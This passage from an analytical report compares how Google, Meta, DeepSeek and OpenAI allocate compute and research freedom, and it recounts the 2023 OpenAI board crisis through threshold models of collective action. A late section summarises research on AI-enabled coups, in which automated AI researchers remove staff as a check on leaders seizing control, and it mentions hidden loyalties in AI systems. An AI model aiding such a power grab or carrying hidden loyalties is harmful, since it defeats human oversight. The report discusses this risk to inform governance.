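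Alignment is now one of the main areas on Chen's roadmap, under the same heading as post-training. Its researchers work close to the most important models, which can be difficult for a separate team. They also seem to compete for chips through the same allocation as everyone else. That process probably favours methods that make a model both safer and more useful over projects that might only reveal a problem with the next model. Without a published quota, alignment researchers can't accuse the company of breaking a promise when they are refused chips.

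## How much researchers choose for themselves at Google, Meta and DeepSeek

OpenAI's research heads rank projects and allocate chips accordingly. Google Brain, a research group Google started in Silicon Valley in 2011, did nearly the opposite. Google wrote on the group's page that members set their own research agenda, while the group as a whole kept a mix of projects with different timescales and levels of risk. Members published regularly at leading academic conferences because they believed open exchange helps the field move faster.

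### Google Brain, DeepMind and the merger

Some of the work these researchers chose for themselves proved extremely valuable. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?*, an essay in defence of the group, lists projects that began as pure research and later had a large effect on Google's profits, including much better machine translation, Google's own AI chips and the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The essay credits the group's bottom-up culture and the example of Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, and predicts that a manager with a business degree would have ended both. The successes don't prove this explanation, because nobody knows what the same people would have invented under closer direction.

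Google Brain's researchers were never entirely free to publish. In late 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

Google Brain also had to divide its chips among researchers who chose their own topics. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then led work on large language models at Google, described the system on the podcast Latent Space in March 2024. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price depended on supply and demand. This resembled the department store Coase had imagined, whose sections bid for floor space. But anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own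 work. Luan thought this was why Google, whose researchers had published the transformer in 2017, did not build a language model as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 after concentrating its chips on a few large projects.

Luan had been on the winning side, so he had some reason to praise its methods. Still, his explanation fits the earlier example of 100 researchers who can't agree to pool their chips. In a market for credits, each researcher can see what the chips are worth to the others, but nobody gets a block of thousands of chips unless somebody has enough credits to buy the whole block.

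DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, gave its researchers more direction. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, and his colleagues built large teams around chosen goals, such as beating a champion at the board game Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis to describe the bargain behind the sale. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told Hassabis that he could spend his best years gathering resources on Google's scale or use Google's straight away. Hassabis took the resources, and later complained that headquarters regarded him as just another employee. Hart and Moore's theory would have predicted something like this, since Google now owned what his researchers needed.

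In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told staff in a letter that they would get access to more computing power, according to Gizmodo. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said that Brain had several language-model projects and DeepMind had others, so he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide Google's chips, best people and best ideas among them. The joint project became Gemini, Google's main family of models.

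The merged company also tightened its control over publication. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report of a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers must get several approvals before publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* quotes a passage in which seven current and former research scientists described the tougher vetting. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

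Google has a decent commercial argument for keeping innovations secret, since OpenAI built its business on a design that Google had published. Withholding unflattering comparisons is harder to defend, because it makes Gemini look better to customers and regulators than it is, and other scientists may waste months on a method that someone at Google already knows is poor.

Google chose the wrong priorities even under central direction. Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and a former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. An engineer told her that in the summer of 2025 the company had failed to prioritise coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed several release dates. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest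 released model behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding. Under the old arrangement at Brain, somebody would probably have been working on coding agents anyway, though perhaps without enough chips to get far.

That same month, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California and now reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to headquarters. One of them said that when something at Google performs badly, the usual remedy is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A spokesperson denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy.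 Both accounts could be true for now, because Pichai can leave research alone while he is satisfied with it. But DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, whose job included refusing Pichai when necessary.

### Meta's open laboratory

Meta at first gave its AI researchers much the same freedom as Google Brain did. In December 2013 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired the computer scientist Yann LeCun to set up a research laboratory, now called FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). LeCun kept his professorship at New York University, and FAIR resembled a university department in that researchers largely chose their own topics, published their results and gave away their code. That code included PyTorch, which became the standard software for building AI models.

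The Information reported in September 2023 that two FAIR teams building separate language models had also feuded over computing power, and that many of the people who wrote the first paper on Llama, Meta's open language model, had left. By then Zuckerberg had set up a product group for generative AI, which took over Llama, the company's most important model. FAIR kept its freedom but no longer controlled Llama.

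In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR. In August he split the division into four groups. A small one called TBD Lab, which he ran, would train the largest models. FAIR would be an "innovation engine" whose ideas TBD Lab could use in its large training runs, according to a memo that Business Insider published.

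So FAIR's researchers could still come up with their own ideas, but another group would choose which ones to test at full scale. In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had also added an extra review before FAIR could publish, and that LeCun had been upset enough to talk about resigning.

Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not from TBD Lab. In a memo that Axios obtained, Wang argued that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". This resembles Coase's argument that giving orders reduces the need for negotiation. But it wasn't clear that FAIR's researchers were holding up Meta's decisions, and Wang himself ran TBD Lab, the group that was spared. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, wrote that he and several members of his team had lost their jobs.

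LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had formally been working under Wang, but he told the Financial Times in January 2026, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Meta could set its priorities without telling him what to study. It more or less left his choice of topic alone and put its chips, new recruits and attention into language models.

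LeCun, like Jerry Tworek at OpenAI, was senior enough to choose his subject but could not get his company to commit heavily to it. Tworek left OpenAI after failing to get more compute for continual learning. LeCun said Meta would be a partner of his new company, which is more support than most researchers would get.

The reorganisation may have helped Meta's models. Meta was ahead of Google in the August 2026 ranking that Nolan reported, a good recovery from Llama 4. But Meta had also spent enormous sums on hiring, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the recovery came from Wang's authority and how much from the people he recruited.

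### DeepSeek's unallocated half

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, claims more freedom for his staff than any of his American rivals do for theirs. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that the company did not define people's roles in advance and had no separate departments. He said anyone with an idea could use the training cluster's chips without approval and work with anyone else who was interested. When an idea showed potential, he added, the company did allocate resources from the top down.

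DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's personal interest. A language model stores information about every earlier word in a text so that it can refer back to it, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. The researcher had been summarising how designs for this part of the model had evolved, and he thought of an alternative that stores the information in compressed form. DeepSeek then formed a team to develop the idea and spent months getting it to work. The new design needed only 5% to 13% of the memory of the usual one. It helped the company charge so little for its V2 model in May 2024 that its larger Chinese competitors cut their prices too.

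The story supports letting researchers choose their own topics, but the researcher's curiosity produced only the first sketch. The rest took a team and months of work, so the company had to assign people and chips to one idea rather than another. Unlike Polanyi's scientists, who could each take the next step on their own, DeepSeek's researcher depended on that decision.

A second account dates from May 2026, when Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, more cautiously described the comments as "widely attributed" to him and reported that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after they spread. If the transcript is genuine, Liang was seeking the investors' money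 and may have made DeepSeek sound more unusual than it is.

Liang said that formal work should take up no more than half of a DeepSeek employee's time. *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026) quotes him in translation as saying, "The other half is unallocated." Nobody manages the researchers or sets them targets in that half, and ChinaTalk notes that they can pursue whatever interests them as long as compute is available. Formal work is assigned from above, and everyone has to take on a part when DeepSeek prepares a new model such as V4. Liang said that some of his staff think the company runs from the top down and others from the bottom up, and that both are right.

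The first half includes work that few people would choose out of curiosity. He said that about half of the core researchers were labelling training data.

An investor asked Liang how he divided researchers between well-defined goals and unsolved problems such as continual learning, which Liang considers the next great obstacle. He answered that continual learning hardly needed an allocation, because it takes ideas and very few chips, so anyone could try it. Tworek had asked OpenAI for more chips and staff to work on the same problem. The two views can be reconciled, because a researcher needs time to think while searching for a method, then a large experiment to prove it once he believes he has found one.

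Nobody at DeepSeek rivals Liang's authority. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes a research team of just over 100 people with only two levels, Liang and everyone else. Three loose groups work on model design, infrastructure and data. Nobody has formal performance reviews or deadlines, and most staff go home between six and seven. Liang attends every team's meetings, most of which are open to the other teams. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with that many subordinates would know little about their work and approve most of what they proposed. Liang learns some of what he would otherwise miss by attending the meetings, so he is probably better placed to overrule people than the flat structure suggests.

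Liang told the investors that he governs by consensus and can only push through what people already want to do. An episode from 2025 casts some doubt on this. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company suffered a serious training failure in the middle of that year, while it was adapting its system to different chips. An insider said that staff did not fully agree on the direction of training, and that Liang made demands that were hard to reconcile with the practical work. V4 did not come out until April 2026. ChinaTalk thinks that the commitment to Chinese-made chips probably caused the failure. That commitment applied to the whole company, and a researcher who disagreed with it could not have trained a rival V4, however much free time they had.

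DeepSeek does not seem to have lost many people over its working method. TechNode (2026) found that the V4 report marked 10 of its nearly 300 research and engineering contributors, about 3%, as having left. A few of these departures mattered a lot. LabIndex names core authors of the company's first language model and of R1, its best-known reasoning model, among those who left, but notes that no group left together. Competitors with rising share prices could offer them more certain rewards, so their departures are weak evidence of whether they liked the working method.

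DeepSeek may not be able to keep this method as it grows. Liang told the investors that some departments would need a strict hierarchy while others stayed loose, and that he had already begun the change because many things could not move forward without it.

### The same decisions side by side

| Organisation | Who picks topics | Who grants compute | Who controls publication | Work outside the main programme |
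|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, to 2023 | Mostly researchers | An internal market in credits | Researchers, subject to company review | Most work was of this kind |
| Google DeepMind, from 2023 | Leaders for Gemini | Leaders | Several approvals, with an embargo on some papers | Scientific projects continue beside Gemini |
| FAIR, to mid-2025 | Mostly researchers | Leaders, with teams competing | Open publication as the norm | Most work was of this kind |
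| Meta Superintelligence Labs, from 2025 | Leaders for the largest models | Leaders | Extra review of FAIR's papers | FAIR continues with fewer staff |
| DeepSeek | Researchers for about half their time | Open access for small tests, the company for large ones | The company, which favours open release | Allowed while chips are free |

After a competitor embarrassed them, Google and Meta both took control of compute and then restricted publication. DeepSeek still publishes freely, but this too is a decision from the top, and its founder, Liang, could reverse it. He said in 2024 that the company lost nothing by being open and that openness gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment.

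### What freedom does for scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people rather than projects. It supports scientists for five years at a time, treats early failure leniently and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically provides three to five years of funding for a project the applicant has described in detail, and is much less forgiving at renewal. The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH grants. They weighted the prize winners so that their earlier record as a group resembled that of the HHMI scientists.

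The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more failures, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before their appointment. These figures suggest that a typical HHMI paper was about 40% more likely than predicted to rank in the top 1%, and about as likely as predicted to fail.

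This is good evidence that the HHMI package works, but freedom is only one part of it. HHMI's scientists also got generous funding and the prestige of its name, and the institute chose people it expected to do well. Weighting can correct for a scientist's past papers but not for a promising idea that only the selection committee knew about.

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied hierarchy inside teams in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*. They used 89,575 scientists' reports of their contributions to papers to identify who had led the research and who had supported it, and divided the number of leaders by the size of the team. A team of eight with six leaders scores 0.75 and counts as flat, while one with two leaders scores 0.25. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for more than 16 million other papers.

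Flat teams produced more novel work. Hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas, and their papers received more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. Hierarchy also raised the output of people at the top and lowered it for those below them. The pattern held when the same person worked on teams of the same size with different structures, so it isn't only because flat teams attract more original people. But a person may choose a flat team for an exploratory project and a hierarchical one for a routine project, in which case the type of project explains some of the difference.

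### Why one large training run is different

A Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator runs her own laboratory. If she fails, the other 72 investigators carry on, and the public benefits from whichever succeed. AI researchers who test ideas on a few chips are in a similar position, but those who train a company's next flagship model are not.

Suppose a cautious experiment always brings a company 5 points, while a bold one has a 10% chance of bringing 40 points and otherwise brings nothing. The bold experiment is worse on average, at 4 points. But if the company runs 20 bold experiments and adopts only the best result, it has an 88% chance of at least one success and gains about 35 points on average. The best of 20 cautious experiments still brings 5. Even with two bold experiments, the better result is worth 7.6 points on average. The cautious experiment is the better choice if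 the company can run only one, as may be the case at full scale.

The same company should therefore tolerate a lot of failure in small experiments and very little in its flagship run. The example assumes that whatever works on a few chips will also work on thousands. If half of the small successes fail at scale, the expected gain from 20 bold experiments falls from 35 points to about 18. That is still far better than 5, but the company learns whether the success it picked works at scale only after paying for the run. Liang's division of the working week follows this logic fairly closely, and DeepSeek's serious trouble in 2025 came in the half of the week's work that required people to agree.

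The scientists in these studies also had the resources to pursue the topics they chose. Freedom to pick a topic is worth much less to an AI researcher who must ask someone else for chips once her idea looks promising. The HHMI result therefore supports giving researchers their own fixed supply of compute more than it supports letting them choose their topics while managers control all the chips.

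Citations measure how useful other scientists find a paper, but a company wants ideas its rivals can't use, at least for a while. Google's transformer paper is one of the most influential in the history of computing, yet other companies captured much of its commercial value. A firm trying to release a model in six months might also accept less originality for the quick, incremental progress that Xu, Wu and Evans found in hierarchical teams. Outsiders can't easily repeat either study on the AI companies, because embargoed papers collect no citations.

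## November 2023: OpenAI's staff reverse a decision of the board

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed three days earlier. The board agreed the next day. Jerry Tworek and Yann LeCun, by contrast, each left alone after losing an argument about research, and their companies carried on without them.

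OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the non-profit's board stayed in control. Microsoft invested $13 billion in the subsidiary and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Her testimony was part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its mission. The case has made many internal documents public, though GeekWire points out that they are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

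### The memo

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Sutskever was questioned under oath in October 2025, and a forum user posted the interview as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those who remained were not obvious friends of Altman's.

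The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He did not check its claims with the other people it named, and said that this hadn't occurred to him. One claim concerned an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review.

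The outside directors had their own complaints. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the board doubted it could trust what he told it. She and Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors held formal authority over Altman, but he controlled most of their information. Sutskever's memo briefly gave them another source. Altman told the court in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

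### From Friday to Tuesday

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors voted 4–0 on Thursday 16 November to remove Altman, with Sutskever in favour, and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also took Brockman off the board. Murati had told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 or 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By Friday night Brockman had resigned, as had the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers.

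On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* recounts that most of OpenAI's employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman that night. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, though he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

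Meanwhile, Murati and other executives were pressing the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, as Fortune (2023) reported on Sunday. At one meeting they said the whole executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or stepped down within 30 minutes. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

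In a letter that appeared on Monday, employees wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company". The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman. The first public count was about 500 signatures, which rose to over 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). They included Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had written the memo and voted for the dismissal. The remaining directors still intended to find out whether employees would actually leave.

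On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board and checked the candidates with Microsoft by text message. Nadella rejected one person with "No", and his chief technology officer answered another suggestion with "Strong strong no". Microsoft's president thought it too risky to let Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted him. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he agreed to an investigation of the events behind his dismissal.

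### A right the board could not use

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the court that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a non-profit board's main duties, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. OpenAI itself reported in March 2024 that the law firm investigating the affair had found that the dismissal was within the old board's discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it.

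The employees had no vote, and the letter could not bind anyone. In this report's terms, the board's 4–0 vote was a collective decision, while the letter was voluntary cooperation, because each person chose whether to sign and the 23 who didn't were free to stay. But without its staff, OpenAI would have had only a name, some code and models that nobody there could improve. Fortune (2023) judged that its investors' stakes could fall to zero.

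The staff's threat to leave was so strong because the board lacked the power that Hart and Moore attributed to owners of equipment. OpenAI's researchers needed an enormous number of chips, which most technology workers can't take with them when they walk out together. But the chips belonged to Microsoft, which also held a licence to OpenAI's technology and was offering to hire the staff, so the board owned very little that they could not also use there.

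Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of hiring the whole team at roughly $25 billion, which included matching their pay and unvested shares. He called this "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than seeing them go to competitors. The staff were therefore only partly responsible for reversing the decision. Without Microsoft's offer, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, though Microsoft also needed them to be willing to sign, or its subsidiary would have had no staff. Investors helped too. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff petition, and other investors were considering legal action against the board.

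The directors knew a good deal about how Altman treated his executives, but they had not foreseen how 770 employees would react to his removal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

### How a joint threat grows

The first people to sign such a letter take a risk, because others may not follow. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he applied the same reasoning to strikes. Teachers without tenure, whom a school can easily dismiss, would probably wait for more of their colleagues to join than teachers with tenure would.

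Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of people who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, someone still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because each of the other 99 is waiting to see at least two people act. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

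Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r be the share who have joined so far. The share who will have joined at the next step is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, it stops after the first window breaks, because 1% have joined and only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower.

Such a chain breaks easily. Granovetter calculated that if many crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 51% would produce no rioters or just one. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such small gaps. In the stalled crowd, the riot would run to the end if one drunk threw a stone for no reason, because two people would then have acted and both people with threshold 2 would join them.

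Applying this to OpenAI is an interpretation, since nobody measured the employees' thresholds. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday seem to have had very low thresholds, because they left before anyone had promised them a job. On Saturday, employees could see from the messages of support how many colleagues felt the same way, and posting one was much less risky than resigning. Microsoft's offer then made leaving easier for everyone at once. In Granovetter's second crowd, lowering every threshold above zero by one would increase the number of rioters from one to 100. By the time newspapers were reporting 505 signatures, about two-thirds of the staff had signed, which was enough for any employee who had been waiting for a majority.

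People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, where 48 have joined. If he counts everyone equally, he holds back. But if 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined and he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. At OpenAI, people worked in small teams and the executives signed early, so many employees probably saw a larger share of signatories around them than there was in the company as a whole.

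The number of signatures could also have risen without employees imitating each other. All of them had heard the same bad news and may have reacted independently, as people do when they put up umbrellas in the rain. Some may have signed on Monday afternoon only because they had been asleep when the letter went round. The totals would look much the same in either case, so one has to know why people signed to tell the two explanations apart.

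### Why they signed

The letter itself reads as a free choice by people who believed the board had damaged the company and its mission, and many of them surely did. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without giving the staff a reason they could assess. According to Courthouse News, even Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them.

Signing the staff letter was weak evidence of trust in Altman. Murati signed it, though she said in recorded testimony for the 2026 trial that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever explained his reversal as an attempt to save OpenAI from the instability the dismissal had caused. He called it "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt, in testimony described in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman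 day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Both could think the board was right about Altman and still prefer his return to the collapse of the company.

Sohail's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* recounts that some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign. The Irish Times reported that staff had also pushed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is hearsay, and anonymous complaints about a letter are easy to make once it has succeeded, but the incentive to sign is plain. A commenter in the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the result to elections in communist states, and said that if Altman came back, nobody would want to be on the short list of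 people who had not asked for him. By Monday night, 23 people had not signed. Staying off the letter therefore became riskier for employees who doubted it, which would push the count towards unanimity whatever people privately thought. Granovetter describes the same effect among delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong but joined in because they would have lost standing by refusing.

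Nearly everyone had a financial reason to want the company to survive. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and employees were about to be able to sell some of their shares at that price, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although a few early ones must have held far more and recent recruits far less. Microsoft had promised to match what they would lose, but only verbally, and some doubted that it would, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about his shares, but on his lawyer's instructions he refused to say what they had been worth. By 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion.

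These motives are hard to separate because employees who believed in the mission, feared the boss or had money at stake would all have signed. A secret ballot would have helped to distinguish them, as would a list of signatures in the order they were added, with each person's shareholding. Without such evidence my guess is unreliable, but what we have fits fairly well with a rough account in which a majority had their own reasons to want Altman back, and pressure explains some of the additional signatures that brought the total to 97%.

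The threat may also have been partly a bluff. A former employee described it that way to Business Insider, and staff generally regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. People sign letters much more readily than they resign, and the board could have found out how many would actually leave only by refusing. But the threat could be credible without all 747 signatories being serious. If the few dozen people who best understood the next model had left, the rest would have had little reason to stay.

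### What remained of the board's power over safety

The new directors had the same legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but staff had forced the previous board to reverse its dismissal by threatening to leave. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience". McCauley said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. The board has since added members and a safety committee, but employees could threaten to leave again.

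Microsoft's offer also removed the most drastic option open to a board that puts safety first, which was to close the company. Toner's remark that destroying the company could serve the mission follows from a charter that ranks the mission above the business, even if it sounds reckless. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in some circumstances, but he was sure that it was not true in these. If the staff had scattered to a dozen employers, closing OpenAI might at least have slowed its work. With Microsoft ready to hire everyone, the same people would have built the same models under Altman, using chips from the same supplier, with no non-profit board above them. Directors who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred a compromise.

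The episode is weaker evidence that staff could reverse a narrower decision, such as a board's refusal to release one model. The directors' case against Altman was mostly about honesty, not a dangerous product, and the part of Sutskever's memo that touched on a safety review relied on second-hand information. Employees who would fight for their chief executive might still accept a delayed release, particularly if their own colleagues had run the tests that prompted it. Their shares would also keep some value after a delay.

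The old board might have done better with more preparation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. They could have questioned the people named in the memo, given the staff specific reasons on the first day and confirmed beforehand that Murati would support them. But each of these steps would have let more people know, and the directors feared that Altman would stop them if he found out. When a board has to keep a planned dismissal secret, it usually has to act before it can persuade anyone.

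### If the staff were easier to replace

The letter worked because nobody could have replaced OpenAI's research staff in time. In Brookings' early 2025 essay *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a leading AI model. The essay argues that employees at AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and that their power will grow with the technology.

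Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could seize control of a country. They argue that in the past, anyone attempting this needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do the same work would remove that check. The argument applies to AI companies before armies, because AI research is among the first kinds of work that these companies, including OpenAI, are trying to automate. Leaders with enough automated researchers could continue without most of their staff, and fewer people would be in a position to notice or object to what they were doing.

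Suppose a company is worth 100 and its leaders think there is a 50% chance that the staff will carry out a threat to leave. If their departure would destroy 90% of the company's value, ignoring the threat costs the company 45 on average, so the leaders should grant any demand that costs less. If AI systems can do most of the work and a walkout would destroy only 10%, the figure falls to 5, even if the employees are just as determined and united as before.

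One reply is that partial automation may make the remaining people more valuable. If AI systems do nine-tenths of the research and only 50 employees can do the rest, those 50 can stop everything, and they will find it easier to agree on a letter than 770 people did. But a company can pay 50 people very well, or choose them for their loyalty. The leverage of a few employees could therefore rise for a while as that of most falls, which is compatible with Forethought's argument about where the process ends.

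Employees also have leverage because of what they know. Someone whose work a machine can do may still tell a regulator, a court or a newspaper what the company is planning, and Nadella's greatest fear in 2023 was that OpenAI's staff would take their knowledge to a competitor. Automation weakens this leverage more slowly than it weakens the power to stop work. The leverage disappears only if leaders can also hide their plans from staff, so Davidson and his co-writers want companies to share information about their systems' abilities more widely. To replace some of the refusal that people once supplied, they also recommend that companies train AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power and let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties.

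In 2023 the employees used their leverage to support the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board that was supposed to oversee him. If the board could have kept the research going without them, its members might have dismissed Altman and kept their seats. But if AI systems did the research instead, the executives who run those systems every day would have a better chance of controlling them than a part-time board would.

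Employees who expect to lose their leverage could use it now to gain more lasting influence. The Brookings essay suggests an elected staff representative on the board, or a works council, a body of employees whom executives have to consult. Either would give staff a formal right, so they would not have to rely on threats. But once they could no longer stop the work, they would need a court or regulator willing to enforce that right.

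## Google staff and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless their chief executive returned. Google's employees have more often protested against their chief executive Sundar Pichai's decisions about what the company sells and to whom. In 2018 they got him to give up a military contract. In 2026 they failed to stop another, although the protesters now included people who build Gemini, the company's most important AI model.

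### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google's cloud division supplied AI software and engineers. Most Google employees learned of this only in early 2018. Executives told them that the software only flagged images for a person to review. Critics inside the company replied that finding objects in drone footage is a step towards choosing which ones to bomb.

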